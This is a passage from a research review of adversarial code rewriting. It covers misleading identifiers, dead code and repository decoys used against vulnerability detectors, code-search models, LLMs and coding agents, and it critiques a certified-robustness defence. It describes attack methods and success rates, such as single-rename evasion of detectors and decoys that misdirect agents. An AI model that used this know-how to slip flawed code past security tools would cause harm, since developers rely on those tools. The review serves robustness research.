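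The proof has a second, smaller gap. It multiplies Δ by the winning share, which assumes that copies that keep a changed name are no more likely than others to get the right label. An attacker would choose names for which this is false. Suppose copies that keep `len` are always right and the other copies are right 85% of the time. With ten names, the overall share is 86.5%, so ENBECOME's formula allows a loss of at most 8.65 points when an attacker renames `len`, but the real loss could be 10 points. Zeng and colleagues have a similar factor in their bound, but they define it as the share of right answers among the copies that keep a changed word. They then approximate it by the overall share, after an experiment in which the changed words were random. Levine and Feizi's formula avoids the problem because it has no such factor. Leaving the factor out does not change the radius in either column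 of the worked example.

Replacing each chosen identifier with a neutral placeholder, such as `v1` or `v2` according to its position, would close the main gap, because copies that differed only in the hidden names would then be identical. This would probably reduce accuracy, since models rely on names, and the model might need training on such copies, as Zeng and colleagues' classifier did. CodeDenoise's random names hardly depend on the old ones, so they come closer to meeting the proof's requirements than character edits do. But CodeDenoise renames only one identifier per copy, which is far too few for a guarantee.

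The radius is therefore an estimate of how stable the vote is, not a proof. The measured success rates are unaffected. The researchers could have tested the radius by limiting attacks to the certified number of renamings and counting how many succeeded, but they report no such test.

### What a radius of 1.63 would cover

The average radius was 1.63 on defect detection, where functions had 6.55 identifiers on average, and 2.39 on clone detection, where they had 8.20. Elsewhere the paper gives 1.85 for defect detection with the same model. According to the abstract, changes to no more than 1.63 identifiers are provably ineffective. An average would not support this even with a sound proof, because some programs have a radius of zero and the attacker can choose the program.

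The paper is also inconsistent about what a radius means. Its definition covers changes to at most r identifiers. In its description of the algorithm, however, r increases until the condition fails, and the answer is guaranteed to be stable only for changes to fewer than r identifiers, so a program with radius 1 would have no protection.

Attacks often need only one or two new names. ALERT fooled a detector by renaming `buffer`, and ENBECOME's opening example renames two parameters, `nbits` to `mp3` and `inverse` to `CPUArchState`. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* describes an attack that renames a single identifier per function. When the researchers optimized the new name against the detector CodeAstra, the attack hid about 81% of the flaws CodeAstra had caught. A sound certified radius of one would stop such single-rename attacks.

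A small certified radius would not stop an attacker who renames more identifiers than it covers, and MHM already changes nearly all the names in some programs. It would only raise the number of queries the attacker needs and perhaps make the changed code look stranger.

The radius also counts only changes to identifiers, so it doesn't cover turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or adding dead code, even if no name changes. The vote still lowered CODA's success rate, probably because most of CODA's success comes from renaming.

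The guarantee would also be statistical, and with the default settings, about one certificate in a thousand could rest on an unlucky sample. Levine and Feizi also point out that a certificate concerns the true shares, while the user sees a vote over a sample. If an attack within the radius cuts the right answer's true share to 51%, a fresh vote over 100 copies will go the wrong way about four times in ten. Like Cohen and colleagues, they deal with this by returning no answer when a vote is too close.

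### A stable answer can be wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people misread certificates as a sign of security. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, whether or not the current answer is right. An adversarial example can have a certificate if enough of its noisy copies get the wrong label. A classifier that gives every input the same answer would get a certificate for every input.

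In experiments, ENBECOME's algorithm avoids certifying wrong answers because it takes the correct label as an input and returns no radius when the vote differs from that label. A user who had the correct label would not need the detector. Without the label, the same calculation would also certify wrong answers, and the CodeBERT detector is wrong on 38% of functions.

The FFmpeg function in the opening example may be mislabelled. The researchers describe it as flawed because it may return a dangling pointer, one that refers to memory the program has already freed. But FFmpeg's `av_freep` sets the pointer to null after freeing the memory, so the function returns null when it fails. It may have some other flaw, but if its label is wrong, a certificate for "flawed" would guarantee a false alarm.

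Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### What the vote costs

ENBECOME runs the model 100 times for each prediction. On defect detection this took 0.724 seconds per function, compared with 0.010 for RoPGen and 0.015 for SPACE. On clone detection it took 1.535 seconds, about 100 times as long as either of the other two.

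The researchers compare this with the training time of the other defences, about 39 hours for RoPGen and 37 minutes for SPACE on defect detection. They count 22 minutes of preparation for ENBECOME, but that is the time to make the copies for 1,000 test functions, and every new function needs its own copies. With this step included, ENBECOME takes about two seconds per function. SPACE takes less total time after roughly 1,100 functions, and RoPGen after roughly 69,000. A large project can contain more functions than that, and a scanner that checks every change to the code would reach either number sooner. With a hosted model, the vote requires 100 paid requests per function.

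Using fewer copies would save money but weaken any certificate. Ten unanimous votes give a low estimate of 0.501, which is too small to certify even one renaming in a function with ten identifiers. Twenty unanimous votes would certify two renamings. Using more than 100 copies did not lower the attack success rate, which was 8.8% with 100 copies and 8.9% with both 1,000 and 10,000.

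## Large language models given rewritten code

Researchers developed most attacks and defences on small models fine-tuned for one task, but programmers now more often give code to a large language model and ask about it in natural language. Researchers have tested whether rewritten code still misleads these models, using different methods to make the rewrites.

A fixed rewrite follows a rule regardless of the model's answers, so it tests how well the model handles unusual code that wasn't chosen to fool it. A transferred rewrite is found by searching against a different, usually smaller, model, and it shows what an attacker could do without access to the target. Searching against the target itself comes closest to the worst case. A model that does well on fixed rewrites can still fail on rewrites found by search.

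### The same code under four sets of names

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed test with fixed rewrites in September 2026. Their framework, Face/Off, renames the functions, parameters and variables that a snippet defines, and checks that its syntax tree stays the same apart from the names. It compares four versions of each snippet:

- the original names;
- similar names, chosen with CodeBERT to be close in meaning to the originals;
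- placeholders, such as `func0` and `var1`;
- misleading names, taken from a randomly chosen unrelated snippet and assigned by type and order of appearance.

The table shows two of the four tasks. In matching, the model decides whether an English description fits a function. In completion, it finishes a HumanEval solution from the function's first lines, without the English description, and unit tests check the result.

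| Task | Model | Original | Similar | Placeholders | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, accuracy | GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3% | 71.5% | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| Matching, accuracy | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 84.7% | 79.7% | 67.9% |
| Matching, accuracy | Llama 3 70B | 94.0% | 91.8% | 87.6% | 70.6% |
| Matching, accuracy | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5% | 86.6% | 85.3% | 73.1% |
| Completion, passed tests | GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9% | 61.4% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
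| Completion, passed tests | GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 73.2% |
| Completion, passed tests | Llama 3 70B | 62.2% | 52.3% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| Completion, passed tests | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 83.1% | 89.4% | 57.5% |

Misleading names gave the worst result in every row. Half of the descriptions in the matching task are wrong, so a model that always answered "no" would score 50%. Most of the drop in score came from models rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of the correct descriptions with the original names and 39% with misleading ones.

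The main results give GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy as 67.6% with placeholders and 71.5% with similar names, but later results give 71.5% with placeholders. The two columns may have been swapped. Accuracy is lowest with misleading names either way.

In code completion, all four models did better with placeholders than with similar names, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with placeholders than with the original names. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because a placeholder has no meaning, while a similar name can mean something slightly different from the original, but they did not test this.

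Code search scores fell the most. CodeBERT's mean reciprocal rank, on a scale where 100 means the right function always comes first, fell from 93 to 73 with placeholders and to 37 with misleading names. OpenAI's embedding model, Text-embedding-3, fell from 91 to 72 and 47 respectively. In summarization, the four large models lost between 23% and 32% of their score under misleading names, while four smaller fine-tuned models lost between 45% and 52%. Like BLEU, the summarization score penalises correct summaries that use different words from the reference.

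Shen and colleagues also tested which names matter most by replacing one identifier at a time. Replacing the function's name lowered summary scores more than replacing a parameter or variable, although the function's name occurs only about once per snippet. They hid names from outside the snippet, without breaking the program, by adding a line such as `var7 = json.loads` and calling `var7` afterwards. This lowered matching accuracy by a further two to four points compared with a control that had similar dead code.

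Adding the dead code to the original functions lowered matching accuracy by less than one percentage point for three of the models, but GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 78% to 64%.

### Answers that follow the wrong names

A model may score lower on renamed code because the misleading names guided its answer, or only because the useful names are gone. Shen and colleagues separated these effects by making the model choose between two descriptions, one of the actual function and one of the function that supplied the misleading names.

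| Model | Original | Placeholders | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the models lost almost no accuracy when the names were placeholders, so they could identify the function from the rest of the code. With misleading names, the same models chose the wrong description 21% to 27% of the time. This is the study's clearest evidence that names can override other information the model can use.

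Results on the other tasks were similar but weaker. Summaries of code given misleading names from another function resembled that function's description more than a random one, but they resembled the correct description most. In one completion example, a function that computes the mean absolute deviation of a list of numbers was renamed `even_odd_count`. GPT-3.5-turbo completed it with code that counts even and odd numbers, although the lines it had been given computed an average. Shen and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not estimate how often it happens.

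### What prompts and fine-tuning did not repair

Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt on the summarization task. One included examples of renamed code with correct answers, and the other warned the model that names might have been altered and told it to replace them with placeholders before answering. Several scores on code with misleading names improved, and scores on the original code changed little, but no prompt eliminated the difference between the two.

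The researchers instead changed the training data for three smaller models, CodeT5, CodeBERT and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. Training CodeT5 only on code with placeholders raised its summary score on misleading names from 11.7 to 15.0 but lowered its score on original code from 22.6 to 20.9. The gap between the two scores roughly halved for all three models. Training on a mixture of original and placeholder code kept most of the score on original code but helped much less against misleading names.

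Shen and colleagues did not train on misleading names, because a randomly chosen source of names gives the model no stable pattern to learn. Their experiment shows that learning to do without names only partly protects a model against misleading ones, but it does not rule out that other training could work.

### A task in which names mattered less

In some of these tasks, removing identifiers removes useful evidence, since a description of a function probably shares words with its identifiers. To test models when the answer does not depend on names, Shen and colleagues asked them to infer the types of 317 variables from 217 Python projects. They chose variables whose type was clear from nearby code, such as a literal value or an arithmetic operation, and removed type annotations and comments that revealed it.

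| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Suggests another type | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

None of the changes from the original was statistically significant. The only significant difference was that GPT-4o-mini did better with the misleading name than with the placeholder.

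The control shows that a false name does not automatically override plain evidence next to it. But the small effect may partly reflect two other differences from the main tests. The researchers changed only one name per example instead of every eligible name, and choosing from a list of 15 possible types is easier than describing a whole function.

The study shows that the large models of 2024 still relied heavily on names, as small fine-tuned models had. Because its large models date from that year, it cannot show how today's models, especially those that reason at length before answering, would do on the same snippets.

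### Models from 2025

In December 2025, Wu and colleagues published a review of security in AI tools for code that included fixed-rewrite experiments on six large models, five from 2025 and GPT-4o from late 2024. The table gives each model's average relative change in defect-detection accuracy across the rewrites, and the share of its previously successful translations that failed after at least one rewrite.

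| Model | Reasoning | Defect detection | Java to Python | Python to Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | −4.4% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Switched off | −14.9% | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No | −18.7% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| o3 | Yes | −13.2% | 11.8% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | −14.0% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | −19.1% | 13.3% | 10.0% |

The defect-detection rewrites were designed to suggest the wrong verdict. Misleading function names worked on all the models, as did adding a sanitizing call that does not fix the flaw. Renaming pointers and arrays to security-related words generally did not work, which fits Shen and colleagues' finding that function names matter most. Adding a safe use of the risky C function `strcpy` pushed some models towards "vulnerable" and others towards "not vulnerable".

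A small fine-tuned model, UniXcoder, lost 6.1% of its accuracy on the same test, a smaller loss than five of the six large models had. Only GPT-4o lost less, partly because some of its wrong answers became right after the rewrites and offset its new mistakes. UniXcoder was also more accurate before the rewrites, with an F1 score of about 0.85 against 0.61 to 0.66 for the large models. However, it had been trained on BigVul, the source of the test functions, and the large models had not. Part of its advantage may come from patterns in BigVul that the rewrites left intact.

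Wu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for translation, where the large models lost less performance than small ones. Their comparison takes the small-model results from earlier papers and tests the large models on only 200 programs per benchmark. The reasoning models lost more than the other models on rewrites that replaced loops, conditions and expressions with equivalent ones (see the table).

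On a second benchmark, whose rewrites reorder a program's tokens, the reasoning models' BLEU scores fell by 35% to 55%, compared with 58% to 72% for the other large models and about 84% for the small ones. The reordered programs no longer run, so these results don't show how the models handle behaviour-preserving rewrites. The percentages also overstate the large models' advantage, because the small models started at an average of 79 and the large ones at between 17 and 29, but nearly all ended between 7 and 13.

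### Authorship and model size

Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, tested how well seven fine-tuned models of different sizes could identify which of 198 people wrote a solution to a problem on LeetCode, a programming practice site. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rewrite each solution in 28 ways, including new naming styles, different loops, extra print statements and removed comments. GPT-4o had no access to the attribution models' answers, so it did not adapt its rewrites to them.

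LeetCode accepted 42% of the 114,016 rewritten programs as correct solutions. A parser also checked that GPT-4o had made the requested change and no other, and 35,498 programs passed both checks. The table shows how often these changed a correct attribution to a wrong one.

| Model | Weights | Success rate | On programs that six models all attributed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | 15.7% | 11.0% |
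| ContraBERT_G | 125 million | 16.6% | 11.2% |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 17.8% | 13.4% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 17.9% | 11.8% |
| UniXcoder | 223 million | 25.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 28.7% | 19.2% |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 56.6% | not reported |

The larger models were easier to mislead, but the evidence that size caused this is weak. Because of memory limits, Dipongkor and colleagues could adjust only 0.24% of Code Llama's weights, which may explain its poor result. Comparing the other models on the same programs narrows the gap between DeepSeek-Coder and CodeBERT from about 11 points to 6. Changing a program's style also changes the evidence of who wrote it, so a wrong attribution is less clearly a mistake than a wrong judgement about whether code has a flaw.

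ALERT, which uses the victim's answers to search for names, succeeded far more often than the fixed rewrites. On the five smallest models, its average success rate was 72%, compared with 21% for renamings by GPT-4o. It could not run on DeepSeek-Coder or Code Llama because it relies on the victim to suggest names by filling in hidden tokens, and these models were not trained for that task. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the two largest models would do under a search, but it does show that testing with fixed rewrites can greatly understate the risk to a model.

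### Claude Opus 4.6 and wrong names in hidden code

In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on deobfuscation, which means recovering readable code from code that a tool has deliberately made hard to read. The tool encodes names and other strings in a table and breaks up the program's loops and branches. Before running it on a JavaScript physics simulation, Guzmán Lorenzo changed some of the simulation's names to false ones, such as `attraction` for a repulsive force and `amplification` for damping.

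In all eight baseline runs, Claude decoded the table and used the false names in its reconstructed code. In 15 of 17 runs with false names, it also described the operation correctly in a comment or explanation, so a variable called `attraction` could appear beside a comment about repulsion. Misunderstanding the program therefore does not fully explain why Claude used the false names.

The wording of the request made a large difference, as the table shows for the physics program.

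| Request | Runs with `attraction` in the code | Runs with `amplification` in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Deobfuscate the code | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Deobfuscate it and check every name, since some may be adversarial | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Rewrite it with correct names | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Write a fresh implementation | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A second program, which finds the shortest path through a grid, gave similar results. The false names remained in all five ordinary runs and in none of the five where Claude was asked for a fresh implementation. Claude also corrected false names when it received the physics program in readable form, but Guzmán Lorenzo ran each of those tests only once.

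Someone who asks for code to be deobfuscated may want the names that were actually in the file. Copying them is then a faithful answer, although it leaves the next reader with a misleading program. But this doesn't justify copying the names in the runs where the prompt asked Claude to check them against the program's operations.

The study is small, with two programs and three to six runs for most conditions. Its only author judged the comments knowing which names were false. Claude had no tools in the replicated runs. These runs show that the model can copy a false name while describing the operation correctly, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

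### Rewrites tuned on another model

Most evidence on deliberate attacks against newer hosted models comes from attacks transferred from other models. Earlier tests were small. Wen and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-3.5 ten examples per attack and model. *Vulnerable Code Search*, from August 2026, describes a larger test on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. As before, the models had to pick the function that matched a description, and the attack had altered two wrong candidates, which made up less than 10% of the input.

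The earlier Python results held across five languages. Accuracy fell by 14 to 22 percentage points. The largest drop was in C++, from 92% to 70% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 92% to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correct function was still in the list, unchanged, and the altered functions still did something else.

Names had to look plausible to have this effect. When the researchers no longer required a new name to keep the original's pattern of underscores or capitals, accuracy fell by only 2 to 6 points. The same change made almost no difference on the embedding models they also tested. The language models therefore seem to give less weight to names that look out of place, which a simple comparison of vectors does not do.

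Embedding search was more fragile. On a standard Python benchmark, the mean reciprocal rank of Voyage-code-3, a hosted embedding model, fell from 87 to about 10 when the attack replaced a tenth of the wrong functions with decoys, which were versions tuned to each query. That test favours the attacker because every query has its own set of decoys. In a shared collection of 500 functions, with one decoy for each of 20 queries, the right function usually no longer ranked first but stayed in the top five about as often as before.

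*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* reported in February 2026 that optimized edits of several kinds, not just renaming, could flip at least 87% of correct defect detections in each of five models and 44% in a sixth, GPT-5-mini.

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the newest models in these studies, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The drops of 14 to 22 points are good evidence that names could still mislead hosted models in 2026, but the best models at the end of that year may not drop as much. None of these researchers searched for attacks directly on a hosted language model, so the worst case for such models is unmeasured. *Vulnerable Code Search* reports the only direct search for attacks on a hosted system, which ran Jha and Reddy's CodeAttack, adapted to code search, on the embedding model Voyage-code-3. It made about 10.8 million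 calls for 1,000 pairs of query and code and raised their similarity by 5 points, while names transferred from the small model raised it by 28.

### Why names sway models

The simplest explanation is that names are usually accurate. In ordinary programs, `sort` appears with sorting code far more often than with anything else, so a model trained on them learns to treat the name as strong evidence of what the code does. To test how well a model can do from words alone, Shen and colleagues shuffled all the tokens of a function, keeping its real names, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to summarize the result. The summaries scored 15.0, the same as for an intact function with placeholder names, compared with 18.8 for the intact function with its real names.

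This result may be specific to summaries. A one-sentence summary can take the right words from a function's vocabulary without describing exactly what the function does, and Shen and colleagues saw no comparable pattern on other tasks. They suggest the model's training as a possible explanation, but they observed only its output.

A second possibility is that models rely on names when the code alone doesn't settle the answer. For example, a snippet may call a function defined elsewhere, so that the name is the only clue to what the call does. This probably explains some of the loss with placeholders, and it fits the type-inference control, where nearby code settled the answer. It does not explain the results when models chose between two descriptions, because three models did as well with placeholders as with real names but made mistakes when the names were misleading.

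Dipongkor and colleagues propose that a model's robustness depends on how many kinds of feature it uses. They measured how much each kind of token contributed to an authorship prediction. The 125-million-weight models relied on comments, operators, statements and other categories, while larger models relied mainly on a few. UniXcoder, for example, relied heavily on identifiers. If a rewrite changes one category, a model that uses many should still have enough evidence from the others.

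The median rewrite affects 11 of the 14 token categories, which leaves little untouched for any model to use. The explanation that models rely on untouched code therefore works better for narrow changes such as removing comments. The training objective may matter more. The two ContraBERT models learned to give similar vectors to a program and its renamed or reordered versions, and they were harder to fool with those changes than the models they were built from. Across all the rewrites, though, the advantage was only one to two points.

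Claude's behaviour on obfuscated code suggests another possible cause, how the model interprets its task. Guzmán Lorenzo conjectures that the model treats deobfuscation like translation, so it preserves the decoded names as source text and puts its own understanding in the comments. The success of the instruction "write a fresh implementation" fits this conjecture, as does a control in which `combustion`, a name unrelated to the simulation, survived as often as `attraction`. But when all the replacement names came from engineering, Claude corrected them in all five runs, perhaps because together they suggested a recognisably different subject.

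The code-search results seem to conflict with this, because odd-looking names had less influence there. But copying names from a table favours keeping even an odd one, while a model choosing between functions can treat it as a warning. If so, no single tendency to rely on names explains all the results. Reliance would depend on what else the code reveals, how plausible the name looks, and whether the request favours keeping it.

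## Coding agents given rewritten repositories

A coding agent is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it work in many steps. The model requests a command, such as a text search or a test run, the scaffold executes it, and the model uses the output to choose the next command. An agent can call a function and look at the result, which could protect it against misleading names. But a repository may have thousands of files, and the agent has to choose which to open before it can test the code in them. According to *LARGER* (Hu, Su and colleagues, 2026), existing agents choose files mainly by searching for words, and a mistake at this stage can undermine every later step.

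### Short programs that the agent can run

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver must recover a secret string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable program. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) turned each of 16 Python challenges into 24 versions and ran a known solution on each version to confirm that it could still be solved. The study tested 13 configurations of nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, with five runs per version. Each row of the table covers 1,040 runs.

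| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| All identifiers renamed | 97.3% |
| Comments added | 97.0% |
| Redundant conditionals added | 95.1% |
| Unused functions added | 94.3% |
| Redundant loops added | 88.5% |
| All four kinds of addition | 64.0% |
| All four, plus renaming | 55.7% |
| PyObfuscator, which also encrypts text and compresses the file | 28.4% |

Renaming made almost no difference. In three of the challenges, the agent only had to run the script it was given, and nearly every configuration solved every version. The other programs are mostly small, so an agent can read the whole file and doesn't need names to find the relevant code.

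Combining the additions did more damage than their separate effects would suggest. If the four kinds acted independently, about 82% of runs would still succeed, but only 64% did, even though the combined version contains less of each kind. On this version, the agents made 8,776 tool calls, compared with 4,440 on the originals, and used the search command `grep` 1,786 times, having hardly used it before. Of all the failures in the experiment, 97.9% came from reaching the limit of 200,000 tokens and 1.1% from submitting wrong flags. Some of the drop in success may therefore reflect the token limit, and Honarvar and colleagues did not test a larger one.

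### Finding the right file

Larger repositories are a harder test. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one by changing the code so that the project's tests pass. This often takes little exploration. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved.

One possible reason is that models have seen these projects in training. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by making the projects look unfamiliar. They reworded the bug report, changed names in the project, reordered definitions within files and rewrote the code near the bug. For the last two changes, they ran the tests to confirm that working features still worked and the bug remained.

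A translator between the agent and the repository changes the names the agent sees without changing the files on disk. For example, Django's `QuerySet` appears as `LedgerSuite`. The translator restores the original names in the agent's commands before they run. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Model | Original | New names only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
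| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

The Gemini row covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, so its larger fall is not comparable with the others. For the other three models, renaming reduced performance more than any other single change. The translator also changes the names in the bug report, so a word search still finds matching code. The drop probably comes from the loss of familiar names, or from new names that describe the code badly, although any translation error would also count against the agent.

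More than 80% of the extra actions were searching, reading and similar exploration. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix. On 110 tasks published after GPT-5.4-mini's release, that model solved 17.27% with or without the changes. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the rewrites remove familiarity without making the tasks harder. But the model solved 19 tasks in each case, so a fall in the same proportion as before would have meant only four or five fewer, which the test could easily have missed.

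Li and colleagues instead made the repository's structure misleading in the places relevant to each bug. They routed imports through chains of four intermediate files, moved constants into separate data files, renamed the file that needed fixing, and placed near-copies beside it. Across eight models, the average share of tasks solved fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.2% to 63.2%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next from 69.2% to 42.6%. Ordinary projects don't look like this, so the result is closer to a stress test than an estimate of everyday performance.

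### Rewrites taken from real commits

Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, began by testing an agent on CyberGym, a benchmark in which the agent has to write an input that crashes a project with a known vulnerability. The agent's result often changed between neighbouring commits that had the same vulnerability. In the networking library Mongoose, for example, one commit moved the code that copies and sends data into a helper function, `tx_payload`, and the agent missed a flaw that it had found before the change.

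To collect such edits, the researchers started with 702,062 commits and kept 2,047 that changed C or C++ code. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, described up to three reusable edits in each. The researchers clustered and merged these descriptions into 48 kinds of rewrite and tested the 21 most common. One moves repeated code into a shared function, another replaces a chain of branches with a lookup table, and another moves a calculation out of a loop. The same model applied the rewrites to the CyberGym projects. The researchers then rebuilt each project, ran its tests and replayed the original crashing input.

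The six agents tested were not told where the flaw was. Each run had a budget of $2 or 100 steps. The table shows success rates, and the last column is the average over the 21 rewrites.

| Model and harness | Original code | Rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53.3% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 26.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 26.7% | 17.6% |
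| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 16.7% | 11.7% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Mean | 32.8% | 20.4% |

The researchers tested agents on a subset of the paper's 186 tasks, each from a different project, because running one agent on all of them would have cost about $24,000. They list 17 or 18 rewritten projects for each kind of rewrite, and the success rates are consistent with about 20 tasks run three times each. The average over 21 rewrites and six agents is fairly steady, but it comes from only those few projects.

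Adding locks around shared data raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 16.7% to 26.7% and Claude Opus 5's from 26.7% to 30.0%, and three other rewrites helped GLM-5.3. These gains amount to two to six extra successes in 60 runs, so chance could explain them. The same locks lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 63.3% to 30.0%.

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol six synthetic rewrites of the kind that earlier studies used.

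| Synthetic rewrite | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reformatting | 66.7% |
| `if`/`else` to `switch` | 65.0% |
| Removing comments | 58.3% |
| Adding dead code | 53.3% |
| Turning loops into recursion | 31.6% |
| Renaming identifiers | 23.3% |
| Mean | 49.7% |

The mined rewrites did more damage on average than the synthetic ones (36.8% against 49.7%), but renaming alone did more than any of the 21 mined rewrites. The mined rewrites were harder to undo. When the researchers told the agent which rewrite they had used and let it tidy the code first, it regained 25.9 points on the synthetic rewrites and 3.5 on the mined ones.

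Combining mined rewrites lowered success further. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 33.3%, 36.7% and 33.3% with three rewrites applied separately, between 23.3% and 30.0% with pairs of them, and 20.0% with all three. If each rewrite had removed the same share of successes in combination as it did alone, the rate with all three would have been about 10%. Their effects therefore partly overlapped, unlike those of the additions to the capture-the-flag programs.

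The choice of tasks probably exaggerates the fall in success, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved all of them in their original form. If some versions of a program are easier than others for no systematic reason, this choice favours easy originals, and almost any other version will look harder. Neighbouring commits do vary in difficulty like this. Reversing four of the rewrites also lowered success on a set of four tasks, from 50% to between 0% and 33%, as we would expect if the originals were unusually easy. But this can't fully explain the fall, because reformatting did not lower success and the five agents that were not used to choose the tasks also did worse.

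Some mined rewrites, such as adding checks before memory operations, may block some of the inputs that used to cause a crash. Replaying one crashing input shows that the flaw is still there, but not that it is as easy to trigger as before.

Even with four times the budget, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 20 points lower on six of the rewrites than on the original code. Of 109 failed runs on rewritten code, only 20% ran out of budget. In the rest, the agent stopped with an input that did not trigger the flaw, although its instructions included a script for testing inputs.

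### Random versions of a whole repository

Mahmud and colleagues measured the average effect of rewriting more directly, by defining a distribution over versions of a repository and sampling from it. To make one version, their sampler:

1. picks three of the 14 kinds of rewrite at random;
2. draws a probability between 0 and 1 for each kind, and includes each source file with that probability;
3. always includes the files that the correct fix changes;
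4. rewrites 70% of the eligible places in each chosen file.

Some versions therefore have only a few edits, while others have edits almost everywhere. Two of the rewrites add decoys, which are unused methods or strings containing words from the bug report. The researchers relied on their earlier tests of each kind of rewrite instead of retesting every version.

The experiment covered two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, with four models each, on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, for a total of 16 configurations of scaffold, model and benchmark. Every agent attempted each task 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 rewritten versions.

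The share of tasks solved fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and in six the fall was statistically significant. The largest fall was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks account for about two-thirds of it. Neither the model nor the scaffold alone predicts robustness. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE-agent and 5.5 with OpenCode, while MiniMax M2.5 lost 2.7 with mini-SWE-agent and 0.5 with OpenCode.

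The rewrites raised costs more consistently. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost 4.0% to 22.9% more in all eight configurations. In one run, Opus searched for a word from the bug report and got a list full of decoys. In another, MiniMax looked at the commit history, recognised the rewrites as the latest change and reverted them. Agents often reverted the rewrites before the researchers limited the number of decoys.

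Code quality also seems to affect how much work an agent does more than whether it succeeds. For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built clean and messy versions of six repositories that passed the same or nearly the same tests. Across 660 runs, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean versions and 92.1% on the messy ones. On clean code it used 7% fewer input tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, whose analyser they used to define cleanliness, so finding no improvement in the pass rate runs against their employer's interest.

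### The average and the worst case

A given agent has some probability p_V of solving the task in version V of a repository. The average of p_V over random versions shows how well the agent will do on code that nobody wrote to confuse it. The lowest p_V shows how badly it can do when an attacker chooses the version.

An agent's average and worst-case success rates across rewritten versions of a repository can differ widely. Suppose an agent always solves a task on the original code. If it still always solves the task on 19 of 20 rewritten versions but always fails on the other, its average success rate falls by five points. The average falls by the same amount if every version lowers the success rate to 95%, but only the first case shows a serious weakness.

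Mahmud and colleagues measure the average and leave out any search on purpose. Their drops are a lower limit on the harm that rewriting can do, because a search using the agent's results could only find worse versions. Their choice of one run per version also suits the average. If R runs cover a number of versions with K runs each, the variance of the estimated success rate is

```
(K · σ² + ν) / R
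```

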